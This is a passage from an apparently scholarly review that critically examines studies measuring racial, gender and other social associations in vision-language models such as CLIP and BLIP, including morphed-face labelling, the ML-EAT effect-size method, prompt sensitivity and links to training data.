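The same study also compared the models' rankings of faces with census data. Wolfe and Caliskan drew 108 faces from each of the four groups and ranked all 432 by similarity to the text "a photo of someone who lives in [state]". They then counted how many of the top 108 came from each group. They repeated this with 1,000 random draws for each state and the District of Columbia, and compared the average counts with 2019 census figures. The match was good for CLIP (R² = .74), weaker for BLIP (.54) and poor for SLIP (.34). This order follows the amount of training data, from 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP to 15 million for SLIP. For CLIP, the correlation for the Black share of the population was .90.

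This is good evidence that CLIP's space reflects real demographic differences between states. A face that scores high with any text about a person would score high for every state, so it could not create the pattern. Despite the high R², the models returned too many Black and Asian faces and too few White ones relative to the census. Wolfe and Caliskan see this as a sign of bias beyond population statistics, but the balanced pool offers a simpler explanation. A model that ranked the faces at random would return 25% from each group, which is far more than the Black or Asian share of most states and less than the White share of nearly all of them.

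Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the counts with the average IAT scores of White residents. The number of Black faces returned for a state correlated with anti-Black bias at .64 in CLIP and .69 in BLIP, while the Black share of the population correlated with it at .60. They suggest that how Black a state is perceived to be matters more for White residents' bias than its actual population. The differences between the correlations are too small to support this. With 51 data points, Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives t values of about 0.8 and 1.1, well short of significance.

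### Racial labels for morphed faces

The hypodescent study examined the labels that CLIP assigns rather than measuring an effect size. Hypodescent, historically the "one-drop rule" in the United States, is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Psychologists had tested for it by morphing one face into another and asking people when the race changed. Wolfe and colleagues did the same with CLIP, morphing Asian, Black and Latino/a faces from the Chicago database into White faces of the same gender.

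An image generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, first found a vector that reproduced each of the two faces. The researchers then moved from the starting vector z₀ to the end vector z₁ in 20 equal steps and generated an image at each one:

zₖ = z₀ + (k/20)(z₁ − z₀), for k = 0 to 20

They produced 1,000 series of 21 images for each of the six pairings. One version of CLIP then compared each image with "a photo of a [race or ethnicity] person" for the two groups involved. The table gives the percentage of images closer to the minority label, by the minority face's share in the mixture:

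| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina-White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black-White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black-White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian-White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino-White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

CLIP clearly favors the minority label for the women. Among the men, only the Black-White series exceeds 50% at the midpoint, and only slightly. It is at 42.5% for a 45% mixture, so it reaches 50% at a mixture of about 48%. The series are not independent, because each starting face appears in several of them. People apply hypodescent more strongly to male faces, the opposite of CLIP's pattern, which counts against the idea that CLIP simply learned the human rule.

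Another difficulty is that the "White" label's similarity to the images varies little from face to face. Its standard deviation is .007 to .010 within a set of 21,000 images, compared with .013 to .028 for the minority labels. In the Black-White male series, its average similarity stays nearly constant and close to that of "a photo of a person". The assigned label therefore changes to "White" when the minority label's similarity falls below this nearly constant level, so that level determines where in the series the change occurs.

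Suppose the minority label's similarity falls steadily from .29 to .25 across a series, while the White label's stays at .265. The label then changes when the mixture is 37.5% minority, which looks like hypodescent. If the White label's similarity were just .005 higher throughout, the change would come at exactly 50%. A constant difference of this size could come from the wording, for instance because captions rarely call anyone "a White person". This problem affects zero-shot labels but not a two-group EAT, where the constant enters both groups' scores and cancels out.

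Wolfe and colleagues interpret the flat line as evidence that White is CLIP's default race, which is plausible. If so, the midpoint result may follow from that default, without a special rule for mixed faces. They also cite Radford and colleagues, who found that CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of people whom human raters had labeled White, but matched the raters for 91.3% of people in the other groups. CLIP thus underuses the White label even for people whom nobody described as mixed. One could estimate this constant bias from the unmixed faces, subtract it, and see whether the midpoint still leans toward the minority label. Without that step, the study doesn't explain why CLIP labels the images as it does.

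The midpoint is also uncertain, because equal steps between two vectors in the generator may not look equal to a person. Experts inspected several thousand of the images, but the study reports no human judgments of where the perceived race changes in each series. Ma and colleagues note that people often classify Black-White morphs near the middle as Hispanic, a label CLIP was not given for that series. When the researchers added "mixed race" as a label, CLIP on average matched the intermediate images more closely to it than to "Black" or "White". But similarity to "mixed race" fell along with similarity to "Black" instead of peaking at the midpoint.

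A test that used photographs of real people would not depend on the generator. Ma and colleagues' 2020 extension of the Chicago database contains photographs of 88 people who identify as multiracial. Ma and colleagues also cite a study in which people applied hypodescent more to real biracial faces than to computer-generated ones, so a test with morphs could understate the effect as well as exaggerate it.

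A valence test used the same morphs. In the Black-White series, images closer to the Black label were also closer to the unpleasant words, with correlations of .48 for men and .41 for women. The relationship was reversed in the Asian-White series (−.43 and −.22) and almost absent in the Latino/a-White series. These correlations don't depend on the height of the White line, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. They could still reflect any feature that changes with race in the morphs, such as image brightness.

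### Varying one facial attribute at a time

Hausladen and colleagues addressed this kind of confound with 18,000 synthetic faces. The faces come from 100 random starting points, each with six versions that combine three races and two genders but otherwise look as similar as possible. Each version appears in 30 variants that change age, smiling, lighting or pose. The researchers compared the faces with words for traits such as warmth and competence, and subtracted the similarity to a neutral text:

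Δcos = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The subtraction removes a difference between groups found even with the neutral text, where Asian women had the highest similarities and Black men the lowest. It would not solve the problem with the White label, because it subtracts the same amount from both labels' similarities and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

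Smiling changed CLIP's trait scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age, which strongly supports using standardized photographs. In two collections of ordinary photographs, the group differences that were clear in the synthetic faces became less clear or disappeared. The largest variation came from differences between individuals in the same group, which is a reason to distrust results based on only a few people per group.

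The effect of race and gender also depended on expression. Frowning Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group, and smiling Black women had the highest. A test on neutral portraits alone would miss this reversal. Holding expression constant removes a confound but limits the result to that expression. The study is also limited because Hausladen and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP and found small differences in brightness between the race and gender variants of the synthetic faces.

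### Newer collections of photographs

The Chicago database's narrow range is a known weakness. *The India Face Set*, from the same team, calls it "U.S.-centric" and adds 142 Indian faces photographed to the same standard. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) provides self-declared race labels for Brazilian faces, but its images come from public footage of politicians, not from volunteers who posed for research.

The broadest alternative is FHIBE, a Sony AI benchmark described by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave informed consent, were paid, and reported their own ancestry, pronouns and age. The photographs vary in pose, lighting and surroundings, whereas the Chicago portraits show only head and shoulders. Xiang and colleagues found strong stereotypical associations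 with pronouns and ancestry in general-purpose models. A project post, *FHIBE*, lists CLIP among the models in which the benchmark revealed biases.

FHIBE replaces the geographic imbalance with a different one, as about 85% of its images come from Africa, Asia and Oceania and only 6% from North America. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that older people and lighter skin tones are also under-represented. FHIBE records regional ancestry instead of race, so researchers can't simply rerun Wolfe's comparisons on it.

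Everyday photographs also reintroduce the confounds that the Chicago portraits exclude. FHIBE labels lighting, pose and camera distance, so a researcher can limit comparisons to images that match on these features, but this leaves few images to compare. Even before such matching, dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

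## What an effect size hides, and whether it predicts behavior

The effect size d is a standardized difference between two groups, so it does not show which way each group leans or how large the gaps are. Wolfe and colleagues designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to report this information alongside d.

### The three levels of ML-EAT

Level 1 is the ordinary effect size. Level 2 gives each target group an effect size of its own. For each attribute word x, one first averages its cosines with all the members of a target group T:

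u(T, x) = mean of cos(t, x) over T

One then compares these averages between the two attribute sets:

d(T, A, B) = [mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over A and B together

If T contains a single word, this is the same as the single-category test (SC-EAT), and the permutation test likewise shuffles the attribute words. Level 3 lists the average cosine and its standard deviation for each of the four pairings of a target group with an attribute set.

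At Level 2, each target group can lean toward attribute A, attribute B or neither, so two groups have nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues count a lean only if the effect is at least 0.2 in size and statistically significant. They call a pattern divergent if the groups lean toward different attributes (two of the nine), uniform if both lean toward the same one (two), singular if only one group leans (four), and non-directional if neither does (one).

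They applied the test to the GloVe vectors and word lists of the original 2017 study. These are seven of the ten results (an asterisk marks p < .05):

| Groups compared | Concepts | Level 1 | Level 2, first group | Level 2, second group | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* | Divergent |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* | Divergent |
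| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | Uniform |
| European, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.49* | 0.35 | −0.39 | Non-directional |
| The same names | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | 1.28* | 1.12* | 0.63 | Singular |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | Singular |
| Math, arts | Male, female terms | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | Non-directional |

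All ten Level 1 effects are large, but only the flowers and insects pair and the instruments and weapons pair diverge. Old people's names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but by a smaller margin than young people's names. In the math and arts test, math words have an average cosine of .10 with male terms and .09 with female terms, and arts words have .23 and .24. These differences of about .01 produce a d of 1.05 because the individual words vary so little.

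The name given to a pattern depends on which effects are significant, and that depends on the number of attribute words. An effect of 0.60 for flowers counts as a lean with 25 words per list, but an effect of 0.63 for African American names doesn't with eight. Level 2 is also sensitive to how close people's names in general are to the attribute words. If they lie closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, every group of names would look pleasant at Level 2. Level 1 cancels this offset by subtracting one group's score from the other's. The Level 2 result for old people's names could come from such an offset, and running Level 2 on a large random sample of names could check this.

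Wolfe and colleagues also applied ML-EAT to HistWords, a series of embeddings of English-language books, one for each decade. The Level 1 effect for math and arts falls to 0.07 around 1960 and jumps to 1.25 in the 1990s, a level last seen in the 1920s. At Level 2, however, neither subject is significantly associated with either gender in any decade from the 1940s on. This is a good reason not to conclude from the Level 1 jump that an old stereotype returned, though the word lists are too short to prove that nothing changed.

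### Results that depend on the prompt

The most worrying result concerns CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues compared sets of images with attribute words, first using each word alone and then placing it in the phrase "a picture that brings to mind [word]":

| Images compared | Concepts | Word alone | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.88* | 1.84* |
| Thin, heavy people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.58* | 1.42* |
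| White, Black people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.05* | −1.20* |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 0.81* | 0.49 |
| Men, women | Career, family | 0.46* | 0.29 |

The phrase turns a large effect in favor of White people into a large effect in favor of Black people. The Level 2 pattern stays the same, since both groups lie closer to the unpleasant words either way. At Level 3, images of White people without the phrase have average cosines of .16 with the pleasant words and .18 with the unpleasant ones, and images of Black people have .14 and .16. The gap is .02 for both groups without the phrase and .01 for both with it. Each large effect therefore comes from a difference between the groups that disappears when the averages are rounded to two decimals.

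An auditor who tried only one of these wordings would have reported a significant racial bias and could have got its direction wrong. The p-value doesn't reveal the reversal, because the permutation test reshuffles the images and keeps the wording fixed. The Level 2 pattern doesn't reveal it either. A more careful auditor would choose several wordings in advance and report d and the raw cosines for each. If the sign changes between reasonable wordings, as it does here, the test doesn't support a claim about which group the model favors. The results for flowers and for body weight hold when the wording changes.

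### Do the scores predict what a system does?

Much of the research on removing bias from word embeddings assumed that lowering the WEAT score would make the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained English and Spanish embeddings and made them more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or moving words closer together or further apart after training. They used the embeddings in systems that detect hate speech and, for English, in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. A pronoun system is biased if, for example, it links "he" to "farmer" more reliably than it links "she" to "farmer". Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores correlated moderately with such errors in a few conditions, but in most the correlation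 was absent or negative.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For instance, one WEAT test compared math with the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations. When they drew the WEAT words from each application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech.

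*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines a different measure of bias inside language models, which had correlated strongly with errors in applications. The correlation nearly vanished (r² = .025) when the measure was calculated on a different dataset from the one used to test the application. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and says that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

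Wolfe and colleagues reply that they designed ML-EAT for social scientists who study human attitudes, not for predicting errors in applications. They also argue that CLIP is an exception to the negative findings because it labels an image by its cosine similarity to each text, so biases found with well-designed tests "will necessarily transfer downstream".

This goes too far, because the label depends on the raw cosines and d is standardized. Imagine two models that each choose between two labels. In the first model, images of group X are on average .03 closer to the first label than to the second, and images of group Y are .01 closer. In the second model, images of X are .01 closer to the first label, and images of Y are .01 closer to the second. If individual images vary equally little around these averages, d is the same in both models. But the first model gives both groups the same label,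 and the second gives them different labels. With CLIP's multiplier on the cosines at its cap of 100, the first model gives the first label a probability of 95% for a typical image of X and 73% for one of Y. In the second model, those probabilities are 73% and 27%.

A classifier's choice also depends on which labels the user supplies. If the user adds a third label that lies closer to every image than the first two do, the classifier assigns it to every image, and the difference between the groups no longer affects the result. Level 3 of ML-EAT is more useful than d for predicting labels because it includes the raw averages. But each average covers a whole list of words, whereas a classifier compares individual labels.

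Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether SC-EAT scores predict how CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, behave in image and text retrieval. In one experiment they took 1,000 images of Black women, made from Chicago Face Database portraits and morphs of them, and computed each image's SC-EAT score for pleasantness. They then retrieved the 500 closest sentences like "This is the word happy" and averaged the human pleasantness ratings of the words. Across 114 such analyses of six groups and three models, the rank correlation between the SC-EAT score and the retrieval outcome averaged .83. It was much lower in some cases, such as .51 for Asian men when BLIP-2 retrieved images from text.

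High correlations are unsurprising because the same cosines determine both the score and the retrieved sentences, and the 50 attribute words come from the same lexicon as the sentences. The analyses of social groups also compare items within one group. They show that images with lower scores tend to retrieve less pleasant sentences, but not that a larger d between two groups leads to a larger difference in what the model retrieves for them.

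Wolfe's earlier studies include more direct checks, using systems that produce text. In the study of sexual objectification, an image captioning system used emotion words about half as often for photographs of partly clothed people as for those of clothed people. In the study of American identity, BLIP identified 97% of the White people in the photographs as American, but only 3% of the Asian people. Both results agree in direction with the association tests, but their size can't be inferred from those tests. BLIP's effect size for "we" and "they" words was just 0.51 for White and Asian faces, so the percentages are far more informative about how it answers questions.

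The captions leave the earlier question about clothing open, but for someone who relies on them, the missing emotion words matter whatever the cause.

### How training data affects the associations

Individual audits can't show why one model has stronger associations than another. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) compared 43 CLIP models, including 29 that other researchers had trained on systematically varied amounts of data. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, from age to trustworthiness. They calculated the difference between two cosine similarities rather than an effect size, for example a face's similarity to "a photo of someone who is outgoing" minus its similarity to the same text with "shy". They then rank-correlated these differences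 with the human ratings.

The average correlations for some attributes, by number of training pairs, were as follows:

| Attribute | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | .76 | .86 | .88 |
| Age | .73 | .84 | .83 |
| Attractive | .28 | .50 | .48 |
| Gay | .30 | .41 | .49 |
| Trustworthy | −.06 | .04 | .36 |
| White | −.03 | .12 | .00 |
| Alert | −.14 | −.17 | −.29 |

The figures for happiness and age mostly show that CLIP can recognize smiles and wrinkles. The result for trustworthiness is more important, because nobody can see trustworthiness in a face, yet models trained on two billion pairs partly reproduce people's guesses about it. More data doesn't make every judgment more human-like, as the row for "alert" shows. The score for "White" may be near zero because the comparison text was "a photo of someone". If CLIP treats White as the default, as the study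 of morphed faces suggested, subtracting that text leaves little association to measure.

The best predictor of a model's agreement with people was how much the human raters agreed with one another (correlations of .72 to .76). Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models more readily learn biases that a society widely shares. Part of the relationship may be a statistical artifact, since raters who disagree produce noisy averages that no model can match closely. In a regression on 27 of the models, the amount of training data also had a significant effect, but the number of parameters did not.

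Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. About 79% of the 3,406 effect sizes had the same direction as human associations. The choice of training dataset was the only significant predictor of effect size. Neither dataset size nor model size made a significant difference. The comparison group was models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word. Effects were 0.33 higher in models trained on the LAION datasets and 0.61 higher in models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality.

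The two studies disagree less about dataset size than they seem to, because Wolfe's team measured agreement with ratings of individual faces, while Ghate's team measured pleasantness gaps between groups. *Data Matters Most* offers another reason for mixed results. In OpenAI's CLIP family, larger models had less gender skew, but in OpenCLIP, a family trained on LAION data, they had more gender and racial skew. Bigger models are therefore unlikely to be consistently more or less biased.

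Ghate and colleagues also found that models with larger effect sizes tend to perform better on 35 image tasks, and they warn that optimizing for performance may amplify bias, but their results barely support this warning for social groups. The correlations were consistently positive (.44 to .82) only in the tests on flowers and insects and on instruments and weapons, where a large effect is a sign that the model understands the words and images. For race, only the test that used images alone gave a significant correlation (.35), and for age no test did. For gender, where a positive effect means the model favors women, the two significant correlations were negative.

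Unlike these comparisons, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset's images. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of images showing women rather than men among those whose captions contained the word. They compared this share with an SC-EAT-style effect size in CLIP, which measures whether the word is closer to pictures of women or of men.

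A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's effect sizes, depending on the pictures of men and women used. It explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for each word. This is some of the best evidence that effect sizes measure something real, because the effect sizes track the training data across thousands of words. The range from 57% to 71% also shows how much the choice of test images matters. The result covers only gender. Girrbach and colleagues call their results for race inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

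### Testing models without access to their embeddings

All of these tests need a model's embeddings, which companies that run closed models generally don't expose. One way around this is to turn the IAT into a prompt, as Bai and colleagues did in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They give a chat model two names, such as Julia and Ben, with a list of words about careers and families, and ask it to write one of the names next to each word. The score depends on how often the model makes the stereotypical pairing.

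Asking a model to sort words works on any chat model and tests it in the form that people use, after safety training. The results don't depend on anisotropy or the choice of layer, but the researcher can no longer see how strong an association is. A model that only slightly prefers to pair "Ben" with "salary" may do so every time and get the same score as a model with a strong preference. The model can also refuse, or recognize a well-known test and answer accordingly. The results still depend on how the prompt is worded, and sorting words is a different task from deciding whom to hire.

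Another solution is to embed a closed model's output. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 3,660 five-second videos from OpenAI's Sora. The researchers typed the prompts by hand because Sora had no public programming interface at the time. They ran 20 frames of each video through CLIP, averaged the embeddings, and used the averages in the usual test. As a check, they compared the scores for ten categories of content with human pleasantness ratings and found a correlation of .91.

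Videos of pleasant concepts were closer to videos of European Americans than to videos of African Americans (d = 1.13), and closer to videos of women than to videos of men (d = 1.07). Across 17 occupations, the gender scores correlated at .93 with the percentage of men in each job in the United States. The method needs no access to Sora's internals, but its scores mix Sora's associations with CLIP's. If CLIP places dark-skinned faces closer to unpleasant scenes, a generator with no such bias would still get a biased score. Human raters confirmed the direction of the results for occupations and awards, but the published checks don't cover the link between race and pleasantness. Running standardized photographs of real people through the same procedure would show how much of that effect comes from CLIP.

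Sun and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid bias to their prompts, which moved all the scores toward women and Black people. For engineers and other jobs that had leaned toward men or White people, this brought the scores closer to zero. But a lower score doesn't always mean less bias. Videos of janitors and postal workers had leaned slightly toward White people, and the instruction pushed their scores past zero to the stereotypical association with Black people.

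Clothing was a problem here too. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of doctor, engineer and software developer, yet the effect sizes were all below 0.5. Sun and colleagues blame features such as work clothes, which affect the embeddings regardless of who is wearing them. For measuring the gender balance of a set of videos, counting the men and women is simpler and more accurate than an association test.
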